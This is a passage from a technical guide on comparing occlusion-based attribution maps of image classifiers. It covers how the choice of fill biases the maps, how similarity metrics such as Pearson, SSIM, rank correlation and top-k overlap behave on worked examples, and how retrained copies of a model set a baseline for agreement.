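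The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues made maps with LIME, which hides random groups of regions. They used eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum, and compared the highest-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. Changing only the colour made the ResNet's maps disagree almost as much as random maps would. Maps made by dropping tokens agreed perfectly because that method uses no fill colour.

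They then tested whether hiding the highest-ranked regions changed the prediction faster than hiding random ones. With a black fill, the test could not distinguish the ResNet's own map from a random one. The ResNet's label changed at about the same rate whether regions were hidden in the order ranked by its own map, a retrained copy's map, the transformer's map or a random map. For the transformer, its own map worked best and the retrained copy's map came second.

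LIME hides many regions at once, which makes it harsher than ordinary occlusion, where a single 16-pixel window covers about 0.5% of a 224-pixel image. One black square is much less likely to make a classifier label a flatworm as a crossword. But the real effect of hiding such a small area is also small, so even a slight reaction to the fill can change the ranking of background regions.

### Different tolerance of the same square

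Two models may depend on exactly the same content and still have different maps, because one of them reacts more strongly to the fill. Suppose that models A and B both lose 3 in log-odds when the dog's face disappears and lose nothing when the sky or the pavement does. Model A hardly reacts to a grey square. Model B reacts strongly where the square stands out and weakly where it blends in. If the two effects simply add up, the maps look like this:

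| Hidden region | Lost content, both models | Reaction to grey, A | Reaction to grey, B | Value on A's map | Value on B's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Sky | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Pavement | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Anyone comparing the two maps would conclude that B depends on the sky. Subtracting each model's average drop outside the face, 0.1 for A and 1.4 for B, would still leave a drop of 1.1 over the sky on B's map, because subtraction removes only the part of the reaction that is the same everywhere.

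Real networks differ in tolerance by far more than this example assumes. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 196 patches and blacked out a random share of them by setting them to zero. Although they call this "PatchDrop", the transformers still received the black patches as tokens, so every network classified the same occluded images. With half the patches black, DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet50, with 23 million, classified 0.1% correctly, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger transformer DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% of the patches black. The transformers also did better than ResNet50 when the black patches covered mainly the object or mainly the background.

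The difference also appears inside the networks. Naseer and colleagues measured the correlation between each network's final features for the original image and for the occluded one. With a quarter of the patches black, the correlation was 0.90 for DeiT-B and 0.32 for ResNet50. With half black, it was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet50.

How a network reacts to hidden pixels depends on its training as well as its architecture. *MixPro* (2023) trained the same DeiT-S with a different way of mixing images and labels, which made it more accurate than the standard version at every level of occlusion. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of their networks with half the patches removed at random, and the new ResNet changed its predictions much less often than the original. Training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because their original ResNet and transformer had the same basic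 augmentation and still reacted very differently. Two copies of one architecture may still need the same caution as two different architectures if their training differed.

A single tolerance figure also cannot correct a map. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) trained DeiT and ResNet models in the same setting and damaged individual patches. Natural corruption misled DeiT less often than ResNet, but patches optimised to cause errors misled DeiT more often. A model that tolerates grey squares well may react badly to another kind of change, so the researcher has to measure tolerance with the fill that the maps use.

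These results are for networks from 2021 and earlier. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) repeated the patch test with patches of 8, 16 and 28 pixels. It included newer convolutional networks, several transformers and models of the Mamba family, which process an image as a sequence without standard attention. Accuracy on the same occluded images again varied widely from model to model.

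### Blur against grey

Changing the fill can also reverse a comparison. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet images into 49 patches. They searched for minimal sufficient regions, the smallest sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the model's original confidence. They then removed further patches and counted the partial explanations, the smaller sets that still keep a given share of the confidence. Their main experiments replaced the hidden patches with a strongly blurred copy of the image. For four models, they repeated the count using zeros as the fill, which they call "grey".

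| Model | Fill | Average size of minimal sufficient region, in patches | Partial explanations keeping at least 80% of the confidence | Partial explanations keeping at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Blur | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet50 | Grey | 7.65 | 21 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Blur | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Grey | 6.98 | 81 | 769 |
| Swin-T | Blur | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| Swin-T | Grey | 6.99 | 171 | 1,374 |
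| LeViT-256 | Blur | 5.50 | 55 | 254 |
| LeViT-256 | Grey | 6.33 | 42 | 235 |

At the 50% level, grey cuts the count by 81% for Swin-T (a transformer), 86% for ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers), 21% for ResNet50, and only 8% for LeViT-256 (a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network). Chance differences between training runs cannot account for the large falls. Three copies of Swin-T, trained from different random starting points and tested with blur, had a mean count of 6,349 and a standard deviation of 488. LeViT-256's fall of 19, however, is well within the standard deviation of 42 for its retrained copies.

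Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T have more partial explanations than the other two models with either fill. But changing the fill reduces the ratio of Swin-T's count to ResNet50's at the 50% level from 24 to 6. At the 80% level, ConvNeXt-T has more than four times as many partial explanations as Swin-T with blur but fewer than half as many with grey. Swin-T's minimal sufficient regions contain more patches than ResNet50's with blur and fewer with grey, so a paper that used only one fill would have reported one of these orders as a fact about the models.

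Jiang and colleagues think that grey is the harsher fill because its edges distort the predictions. They suggest that Swin-T needs fewer patches with grey because the fill also weakens the evidence for competing classes. But blur leaves colours and rough shapes visible, so the high counts with blur may be partly due to information that it doesn't hide. The table cannot distinguish these explanations, and both are probably partly right. The fill made less difference in their cross-testing experiment, in which one model classifies from the regions that matter to another. The models fell into similar groups with blur and with zeros.

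### Attempts at a fairer fill

A fill that looks like the rest of the image should cause a weaker reaction. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, developed one called noisy linear imputation for their evaluation method, ROAD (Remove and Debias). It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

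missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1, since 4/6 + 4/12 = 1. When a neighbour is missing too, its value is another unknown, so the computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, so that a network cannot learn to recognise the exact averages.

Rong and colleagues found that when a test replaces the pixels an attribution map ranks highest with a constant value, the outline of those pixels can reveal the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the patterns of hidden and visible positions from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A small detector network could identify pixels with a constant fill almost perfectly, but it made far more mistakes with noisy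 linear imputation.

Noisy linear imputation also made the evaluations more consistent. Two common tests rank attribution methods by hiding pixels, one starting with the most important and the other with the least important, and good methods should do well in both. Without retraining the classifier, the rank correlation between the two rankings of eight methods was 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.58 with noisy linear imputation. Retraining on the filled images also changed the rankings much less with this fill. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were hidden first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were. Without retraining, testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with noisy linear imputation and 18 seconds with a constant fill.

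An occlusion map uses a square window that visits every position and has the same outline in every image, so the window's shape gives no information about the class. The shape of the hidden area does give information about the class whenever a researcher uses a map to choose which regions to hide. The fill is still useful for square windows because it continues the colours at the border smoothly inwards, which avoids hard edges. In a large window, it leaves a smooth patch with only faint noise, which may look unusual in the middle of fur or leaves.

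Other researchers have changed the procedure or the model instead. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes OCCLUSION+, a modified form of occlusion. In photographs with several objects of the target class, its maps marked all the objects where ordinary occlusion marked only one, and users rated them as better explanations. But high ratings do not show that a map matches what the model depends on. Retraining both models on occluded images puts the fill in their training data, but it also produces new models, so a company comparing two classifiers it already uses would learn about the retrained versions instead. The company would also have to pay for the training, which took Jain and colleagues about 20 hours on four graphics processors for one ResNet-50.

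For medical imaging, Geiger and colleagues argue for a stricter standard: the replacement for a diseased image should carry no evidence of the disease, look like a plausible scan and stay close to the original. They generated healthy versions of gullet pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans, and used them as reference images for Integrated Gradients. This method adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. With a reference of zeros, 85% of the attribution in the pressure recordings fell outside the area that the data set marks as diseased. The best generated reference reduced this to 72%. The figure fell from 92% to 85% for the X-rays and from 65% to 60% for the brain scans.

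Geiger and colleagues used two kinds of generator. The first adjusts the image using feedback from the classifier until the classifier classifies it as healthy, so two classifiers would get different fills. The second, a diffusion model, adds noise to the image and then removes the noise, with an instruction to produce a healthy scan. It doesn't use the classifier, so the same fill can be used to compare both models.

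In the same study, Geiger and colleagues tested attribution maps by hiding the highest-ranked pixels with three replacements: the mean of the image, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average healthy scan at each position. The results varied with the replacement even though the maps stayed the same, and the researchers found no clear rule for choosing one. They also tried a map that was zero everywhere outside the diseased area. Hiding its top-ranked pixels did not consistently make confidence fall fastest. The classifier may have used information outside the marked area, or the fill may have affected its output more than the lost content did. The researchers could not tell which, and decided not to use these tests to judge whether a map was medically meaningful.

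### Comparing the models with two fills

No fill hides everything and adds nothing in every kind of model, so a comparison needs at least two.

1. Choose two fills with different weaknesses. A constant grey hides all the content but adds edges, while blur avoids the edges but leaves some content. Black and grey are too similar to check each other. Noisy linear imputation can take the place of blur if colour is likely to matter.
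2. Insert each fill into the shared image before either model's preprocessing, and record its exact colour or the strength of the blur.
3. Measure how well each model tolerates each fill. Hide randomly chosen windows covering, for example, 5%, 10% and 25% of the image, and record both models' accuracy. If one model's accuracy falls much faster with grey than with blur, its grey map needs particular caution.
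4. Make both models' maps with both fills. This doubles the number of passes.
5. Compare each model's grey map with its own blur map. This shows how much a map can change when only the fill does.
6. Compare the two models' maps separately for each fill and report both results. An average would hide any disagreement.
7. If the two fills lead to different conclusions, try a third on a smaller sample. Dropped tokens suit two standard vision transformers with the same patch size, and generated content that does not depend on either classifier suits any pair.

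Suppose that the rank correlation between the two models' maps is 0.75 with blur and 0.40 with grey. The blur result alone would suggest that the models depend on much the same regions, while the grey result alone would suggest that they do not. Model A's own two maps correlate at 0.85, but model B's correlate at only 0.45. Changing the fill therefore alters B's map almost as much as changing the model does, so the low correlation with grey is weak evidence that the models depend on different regions. The high correlation with blur may overstate their agreement, because blur leaves colours that both models can use. The researcher should report that the overall comparison is unresolved. The comparison may still be clear for individual regions. If hiding the dog's face causes the largest drop in both models with both fills, that finding does not depend on which of the two fills is used.

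## Turning two maps into a similarity score

Two occlusion maps on the same grid are two lists of numbers, which a formula can combine into a single score. The common formulas often give different scores because they measure different kinds of similarity. The example below shows two models' maps of one image on a 3 × 3 grid.

| Row | A, left | A, middle | A, right | B, left | B, middle | B, right |
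|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Bottom | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Both models depend most on the centre cell. After that, A depends most on the cell to the right of centre, and B on the cell to the left. The similarity of these two maps is 0.87, 0.72, 0.67 or 0.50, depending on the formula.

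### Comparing the values

The Pearson correlation is high when cells that are far above average in one map are also far above average in the other:

r = sum of (a − mean a)(b − mean b) / √( sum of (a − mean a)² × sum of (b − mean b)² )

Here a and b are a cell's values on the two maps. The means are 0.133 for A and 0.117 for B. The centre cell is 0.467 above A's mean and 0.233 above B's, and the product of these deviations is 0.109. The products for all nine cells sum to 0.151, and the squared deviations sum to 0.278 for A and 0.158 for B. The correlation is therefore 0.151 / √(0.278 × 0.158) = 0.72.

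The centre cell supplies 72% of the numerator. The correlation of the other eight cells is only 0.51, so a high Pearson score can come mostly from one shared peak. Multiplying a map by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the score. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) point out in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that, because the formula is symmetric, it cannot show whether a low score comes from a region missing from one map or an extra region in it. They tested eight measures on maps of where people look in photographs, but much of what they found applies to any pair of maps.

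Engineers developed the structural similarity index (SSIM) to judge how closely a distorted picture resembles the original. It compares the means, variances and covariance of the two maps within a small window:

SSIM = (2 × mean a × mean b + C1) / ((mean a)² + (mean b)² + C1) × (2 × covariance + C2) / (variance a + variance b + C2)

The constants C1 and C2 prevent division by zero. The usual choices are (0.01L)² and (0.03L)², where L is the range of possible values. On a full-sized map, software slides the window across the grid and averages the SSIM values. If the 3 × 3 grid is a single window and L is 1, the two factors are 0.991 and 0.699, and the SSIM is 0.69. Unlike Pearson correlation, SSIM also falls when one map has larger values than the other.

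SSIM is harder to interpret on attribution maps than on pictures. Where both maps are nearly blank, the constants dominate both fractions and SSIM is close to 1, so a large empty background raises the average. Noise lowers it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, for fixed means and non-negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for random noise. Noise with the same means and variances as the example would score about 0.02. A low SSIM between two models may therefore mean only that one of the maps is noisy.

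### Comparing the order

The Spearman rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a cell's ranks on the two maps and n is the number of cells. Five of the nine cells have the same rank on both maps, and the other four differ by two places each. The squared differences sum to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/720 = 0.87.

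This rank correlation is higher than the Pearson correlation because ranking discards the size of the differences. The middle right cell falls from 0.20 on A's map to 0.05 on B's, but only from second place to fourth. Three of the five exact rank matches are also cells where neither model's score fell by more than 0.05.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists Kendall's τ, another rank measure, with Spearman's ρ and top-k overlap as common ways to compare attributions. Kendall's τ compares the order of each pair of cells on the two maps. In the example, 30 of the 36 pairs are in the same order on both maps and 6 are not, so τ = (30 − 6)/36 = 0.67. Spearman's ρ for the same two maps is 0.87.

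Rank correlation does not always give a higher similarity score than Pearson correlation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared a transformer's maps before and after randomising its layers, and found more similarity with Pearson.

### Comparing the most important regions

Other measures keep only the highest cells of each map. If S and T are the sets of the k highest cells, then

top-k overlap = (cells in both S and T) / k

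intersection over union = (cells in both) / (cells in either)

Dice coefficient = 2 × (cells in both) / (cells in S + cells in T)

For k = 3, A's set is the centre, middle right and bottom middle, and B's is the centre, middle left and bottom middle. Two cells are in both sets and four are in at least one. The top-3 overlap is 2/3 = 0.67, the intersection over union is 2/4 = 0.50 and the Dice coefficient is 4/6 = 0.67.

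When both sets have k cells, Dice equals the top-k overlap, and intersection over union equals o / (2 − o), where o is that overlap. Reporting more than one of these measures therefore adds no information, but the choice between them matters when the regions differ in size.

Two unrelated maps also share some top cells by chance. Each of A's top k cells has a k/n chance of being in B's top k, so the expected overlap is k/n, or 3/9 = 0.33 in the example. Of the 84 ways to choose three cells out of nine, 19 share at least two with A's set, so a random map would match A at least as well as B does 23% of the time. On the 28 × 28 grid from the earlier procedure, the top 10% is 78 of 784 cells, and the expected overlap is 0.10. If the important cells form clumps, the expected overlap stays the same, but the overlap varies much more from image to image.

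None of these three formulas considers how far apart the unshared cells are. The Hausdorff distance does. For every cell in either set, find the nearest cell in the other set, and take the largest of these distances:

H(S, T) = max( largest distance from a cell of S to its nearest cell in T, largest distance from a cell of T to its nearest cell in S )

In the example, the unshared cells are each one cell away from the centre, which is in both sets, so the Hausdorff distance is 1 cell. This distance depends only on the cell with the worst match, so if 77 of 78 cells match exactly and the last is 20 cells from the rest, the distance is 20 cells. The mean of the nearest distances is less sensitive to a stray cell. In the example, it is (1 + 1)/6 = 0.33 cells.

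The earth mover's distance uses the whole map and needs no threshold. It treats each map as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. When each map in the example is divided by its sum, about 33% of the total has to move, mostly by one cell, and the earth mover's distance is 0.37 cells.

Bylinskii and colleagues found that the earth mover's distance changes little when a map has scattered gaps. They set a random half of the above-average pixels in human gaze maps to zero and compared the results with the originals. The Pearson correlation fell to 0.70, which is 30% of the way to the score of a uniform map. The earth mover's distance moved only 3% of the way, because weight from nearby pixels had to move only a short distance to fill the gaps. The measure also gives a good score to a map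 whose weight lies between two important places. If one classifier depends on a car's two headlights and another on the grille between them, the distance may be small even though they share no region.

### Changes that a score can miss

Three small edits to B's map show how much the measures differ in what they detect:

- Background rearranged: B's values in the top row and the two bottom corners become 0.03, 0.00, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. No cell changes by more than 0.04.
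- Peaks swapped: the centre and bottom middle exchange values, so the centre falls from first place to third.
- Centre negative: the centre becomes −0.35, so hiding it raises B's score.

| Measure | Original | Background rearranged | Peaks swapped | Centre negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.51 | −0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| SSIM | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.33 |
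| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hausdorff distance, in cells | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman correlation changes most when the least important cells change rank. In most photographs the background fills far more cells than the object, so the random order of background cells can dominate the correlation.

None of the three region measures detects any of the edits, even the last, which reverses the effect of the most important cell. That edit makes the centre negative, so the middle right cell takes third place on B's map with a value of only 0.05. The measures miss the change because this cell happens to be in A's set.

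*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines stricter versions of top-k overlap. Rank agreement counts a shared cell only if it has the same position in both lists, and it falls from 0.67 to 0 when the peaks are swapped. Sign agreement counts a shared cell only if it has the same sign in both maps. With cells ranked by absolute value, it falls from 0.67 to 0.33 when the centre is negative. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), which compares the explanations of pairs of models, adds a yes-or-no test of whether every top-k feature of either model has the same sign in the other. The original maps pass this test but fail it when the centre is negative.

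Small shifts cause the opposite problem. Suppose A's ten highest cells form a vertical line along a lamp post, and B's form the same line one column to the right. The overlap is 0, as it would be if B depended on the far corner of the image, but the Hausdorff distance is only 1 cell.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues measured this effect in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023) by comparing maps from the same model before and after tiny changes to the image. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small images, the 100 highest pixels had an overlap of about 0.4 after changes designed to disturb the map. The overlap rose above 0.9 when pixels up to one pixel apart also counted as matches. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients maps had an overlap of 0.26 after random changes to the image, which rose to 0.71 with a tolerance of three pixels.

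Tolerance also raises the score expected by chance. A three-pixel tolerance surrounds each pixel with a 7 × 7 square, so 1,000 scattered pixels can cover up to 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Two unrelated maps could then score close to 1. Kamath and colleagues report a survey in which 70% of the answers agreed better with the tolerant measure than with plain overlap. This is weak support for the tolerant measure, because they counted an answer in its favour even if the participant found the two maps different but thought both fitted the image.

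*Challenging the Black Box* (2024), a comparison of attribution methods on agricultural and forestry images, takes the opposite view, that attribution maps are too simple in structure to need adjustment for shifts. This is more plausible for occlusion maps than for gradient maps, since each cell averages over windows many pixels wide. But the two maps' peaks can still land in neighbouring cells when an object's edge runs along a cell boundary.

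Most of these measures are unreliable when a map is nearly flat. Suppose a third model's nine values all lie between 0.010 and 0.014, and shifting the grid by a few pixels changes each by up to 0.005. The order of the cells is then mostly noise, but Spearman correlation and top-3 overlap still depend on it. Pearson correlation is also unreliable here, because it ignores the scale of the map. The only sign of the problem is the size of the largest drop, which none of the scores includes.

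### Sign, scale, smoothing and threshold

Some software and many published comparisons take absolute values before scoring, which turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. With the centre of B's map at −0.35, this would restore the original Pearson score of 0.72. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of an Inception v3 network with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. For Integrated Gradients, the Spearman correlation of the absolute values stayed high even after they randomised several blocks of layers. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Absolute values can therefore make a trained network and a largely untrained one look alike. The sign has a clear meaning in occlusion maps, so it is better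 to keep it.

Multiplying each map by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not affect Pearson, Spearman or top-k overlap, but it does affect SSIM. The example's SSIM is 0.69 without rescaling, 0.65 after dividing each map by its highest value and 0.72 after dividing each by its sum. The constants in the SSIM formula matter even more. If the software assumes pixel values from 0 to 255, L is 255 and the SSIM of the same two maps exceeds 0.999. Maps of probability drops from very confident models can have the same problem, because their values are tiny compared with an L of 1.

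Dividing a map by its sum is common. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of desirable properties of explanations, describes it as the first step for all the image measures it lists. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) turns model maps and human gaze maps into probability distributions before computing the Jensen-Shannon and chi-square similarities and the Pearson correlation. A probability distribution cannot have negative values, so this step discards or changes the evidence against the class. Dividing a signed map by its sum is worse, because positive and negative values may cancel to almost zero, which inflates the map, and a negative sum reverses every sign.

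Smoothing makes chance agreement more likely. For two unrelated maps of 784 independent cells, the standard deviation of the Pearson correlation is about 0.04. If smoothing leaves only about 16 independent patches, the standard deviation rises to about 0.26, and a correlation of 0.5 is no longer surprising. Smooth maps of photographs also tend to share a bright middle, because photographers centre their subjects. In the study by Bylinskii and colleagues, human gaze maps had a mean correlation of 0.38 with a plain blob in the middle of the image, and 0.20 with the gaze map of a different, randomly chosen image.

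Cleaning up maps can raise the similarity score between two classifiers. Bansal and colleagues compared maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 with gradient maps of its robust version. The mean SSIM was 0.239 when both were plain gradients, and 0.377 when they made the ordinary network's map with Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals and gives cleaner pictures.

Smoothing only one of the maps can lower the score instead. In *Time to Focus* (2022), a comparison of attribution methods for time series, the top 10% of points from Dynamask overlapped less than expected with those from other methods, because Dynamask smooths its maps internally. The safest choice is to apply no smoothing beyond the averaging of overlapping windows, which is the same for both models.

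The threshold can change the result as much as the formula does. In the example, the top-k overlap is 1.00 for k = 1, 0.50 for k = 2, 0.67 for k = 3 and 1.00 for k = 4. Published thresholds vary widely. *Time to Focus* uses the top 10%, *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) uses the top 25%, and Kamath and colleagues use 1,000 pixels for large images. A fixed k selects the same number of cells from both maps. A cut-off at half of each map's highest value would select one cell for A and three for B, so the overlap would also depend on how peaked each map is.

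### What to report

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, show why one similarity measure is not enough. They trained up to 100 small networks per data set on tables and text, changing only the random starting weights. For each network, they ranked ten pairs of attribution methods from most to least similar, then compared the rankings across networks. With Euclidean distance between the attributions, the mean Kendall correlation between rankings was 0.94 on a breast cancer data set and 0.95 on a set of radar signals. With top-8 overlap, the rankings were much less stable, with mean correlations of 0.66 and 0.63.

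Averaging several measures into one score, as *The Generalizability of Explanations* does with Pearson, Spearman and top-k accuracy, hides such disagreements. For two occlusion maps, four separate figures cover most of the failures above:

1. The Pearson correlation of the signed maps, which shows whether the strong regions match in size and direction. If only saturated probabilities are available, Spearman is the better choice, with the caution about background.
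2. The top-k overlap for the top 5%, 10% and 20% of cells, ranked by absolute value, next to the chance level k/n. Sign agreement for the same cells shows whether the shared regions act in the same direction.
3. The mean nearest distance between the two top-10% sets, as a fraction of the image's width. A low overlap with a short distance points to a small shift.
4. The largest absolute value on each map, to identify flat ones. If it is no larger than the change caused by shifting the grid, the similarity score for that image means little.

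The researcher should compute these figures for each image before combining them. Averaging the maps over all images first would leave each model with a blob in the middle, and these blobs would match for almost any pair of models. Computing one correlation over the cells of all images is also misleading, because the images with the largest drops would dominate it.

The same mean over images can come from very different patterns of agreement. For example, one pair of models might have a Pearson correlation close to 0.70 on each of 500 images, while another pair has 0.95 on 350 images and 0.12 on the other 150. Both means are about 0.70, but the second pair agrees closely on most images and hardly at all on the rest. If those 150 images are mostly of animals in water, the researcher has found a specific difference between the models that the mean would have hidden. Bansal and colleagues similarly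 found that the average accuracy of the explanations over the data set hardly showed how sensitive individual maps were to the settings.

A histogram of the scores shows such a split. If there is no room for one, the median, quartiles and share of images at or below the chance level are a good substitute. The images with the lowest scores are worth looking at individually, but a single score is weak evidence. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that measures of how faithful a map is to its model can be statistically unreliable for individual maps. Similarity scores may well have the same weakness.

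To estimate the uncertainty of the median, the researcher can draw 500 images at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, recompute the median, and do this a thousand times. Each draw has to be a whole image because neighbouring cells in a map are not independent. Treating all 392,000 cells as separate observations would make the median look far more certain than it is.

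## How much agreement to expect

A similarity score means little without a baseline. Suppose the maps of models A and B have a median Pearson correlation of 0.40 over 500 images. If two copies of A, trained identically except for their random starting weights, correlate at only 0.45, then B resembles A almost as closely as another copy of A would. If the copies correlate at 0.95, A and B depend on noticeably different regions. And if A's map of a dog correlates at 0.38 with B's map of a bicycle, nearly all of the 0.40 comes from something other than the content of the images.

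The ceiling for agreement is the level found between retrained copies of one model, and the floor is the level found between unrelated maps. Both depend on the images, the window, the fill, the class score and the similarity formula, so a researcher has to measure them with the same settings as the comparison and can use a ceiling from another paper only as a rough guide.

### Equally accurate models with different maps

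Training a neural network involves chance. The weights start at random values, the training images come in a random order, and many networks use dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each step. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so training with a new seed produces a different network from the same data and design. The networks are usually about equally accurate, but they may depend on different parts of the input.

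This is the Rashomon effect, named after an Akira Kurosawa film that shows one crime from four conflicting perspectives. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the term into machine learning in 2001 (*Can we Agree?*, 2023). A Rashomon set is a group of models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's.

Two highly accurate classifiers can still produce different occlusion maps. Test accuracy measures only the labels a model gives to ordinary photographs, while an occlusion map also depends on the model's scores for occluded photographs.

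Müller and colleagues also measured how much the outputs and attributions of their retrained networks differed. They kept only networks within 5% of the best accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean distance between two networks' outputs was between 0.002 and 0.032 on their four data sets. The attributions were very diverse in most cases, even though the researchers compared only examples that both networks gave the same label. Their data were tables and news texts, so the result may not fully carry over to images. Neighbouring pixels are often similar, and an occlusion window covers many at once, which may make maps of photographs more stable.

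Part of the disagreement in such studies can come from the attribution method. LIME and KernelSHAP sample random sets of features to hide, and Müller and colleagues found that Captum's default number of samples was too small for many of their networks. Two runs on the same network could then give different results. Occlusion with a constant fill uses no random samples, so any difference between the maps of retrained copies comes from the networks.

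### Retrained copies of one design

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, studied the effect in medical images. They trained copies of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to detect oedema (excess fluid) in chest X-rays, using a set of 77,483 images. The copies were about 76% accurate. They then took the attribution maps of two copies and trained a simple classifier to tell which copy each map belonged to. Their consistency score is

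consistency = 1 − mean of 2 × |accuracy of the simple classifier − 0.5|

The score is 1 if the classifier can only guess which copy a map came from and 0 if it is always right. SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of visible features. For copies of DenseNet-121 with different seeds, the consistency of SHAP maps was 0.33, which corresponds to identifying the right copy about 83% of the time. An ensemble of three DenseNets scored 0.34, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.17. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, copies of a ResNet18 with over 99% accuracy scored 0. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose training has a single best solution, scored 0.94.

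These scores show that retraining changes the maps detectably, but not how large the change is. If every map from one copy were slightly brighter in one corner, a classifier could separate the two sets perfectly even though the maps correlated at 0.99. A consistency of 0 is therefore compatible with a high ceiling. However, in the X-rays that Watson and colleagues show, the differences appear over the lungs and heart as well as in the background, which suggests that they are of some importance.

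Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on occlusion itself in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whose images are 32 and 28 pixels wide. They grouped the trained networks into pools of 100. Within a pool, the networks differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training images, only in the dropout, or in all three. With two datasets and four batch sizes (the number of images processed in each training step), this made 32 pools and 3,200 networks.

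Accuracy hardly varied within a pool. Mean accuracy ranged from 85.7% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.7% to 93.1% on Fashion-MNIST, with standard deviations of at most 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points, respectively. Predictions for individual images varied much more. At least two of the near-best networks in a pool gave different labels for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, and usually for less than a fifth of the Fashion-MNIST test images.

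Apicella and colleagues then compared the maps of every pair of near-best networks, using only images that both assigned to the same class. They measured the overlap of the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of values for occlusion, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. All four methods showed similar trends, and the maps of equally accurate networks differed noticeably. On the image data sets, the results depended little on which source of randomness varied, or on whether the comparison included networks within 0.1 percentage points of the best accuracy or within 3 points.

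This makes a ceiling easier to measure. For networks like these, it seems enough to retrain with a new seed, without separating the sources of randomness or matching the copies' accuracy exactly. On three tabular data sets, however, changing the starting weights generally lowered the overlap more than changing the data order or the dropout. Those experiments used a different type of network, so Apicella and colleagues could not tell whether the data or the architecture caused the difference. The safest procedure is to vary everything that would vary in a new training run.

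The paper plots the overlaps without listing their values, and the overlap for a ResNet-20 on tiny images would be a poor ceiling for 224-pixel photographs anyway. The paper also includes only images on which the copies' predictions match. Copies probably agree more on those images than on the rest, so a researcher who uses this restriction for the ceiling has to use it for models A and B too.

The top 10% of values in two unrelated maps should overlap by 10% on average, whatever the size of the maps. A larger map only makes the overlap vary less around that figure. Apicella and colleagues suggest that incidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10 because the top 10% of its maps contains about 307 values, while in a table it contains only a handful. But any extra agreement on images seems better explained by objects being near the middle of most pictures.

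The amount of training data also affects the ceiling. According to Apicella and colleagues, *Can we Agree?* found that explanations from equally accurate models become more stable as the training set grows. Training the copies on a tenth of the data to save time may therefore give a ceiling that is too low, which would make models A and B look more alike than they are.

### Agreement across architectures

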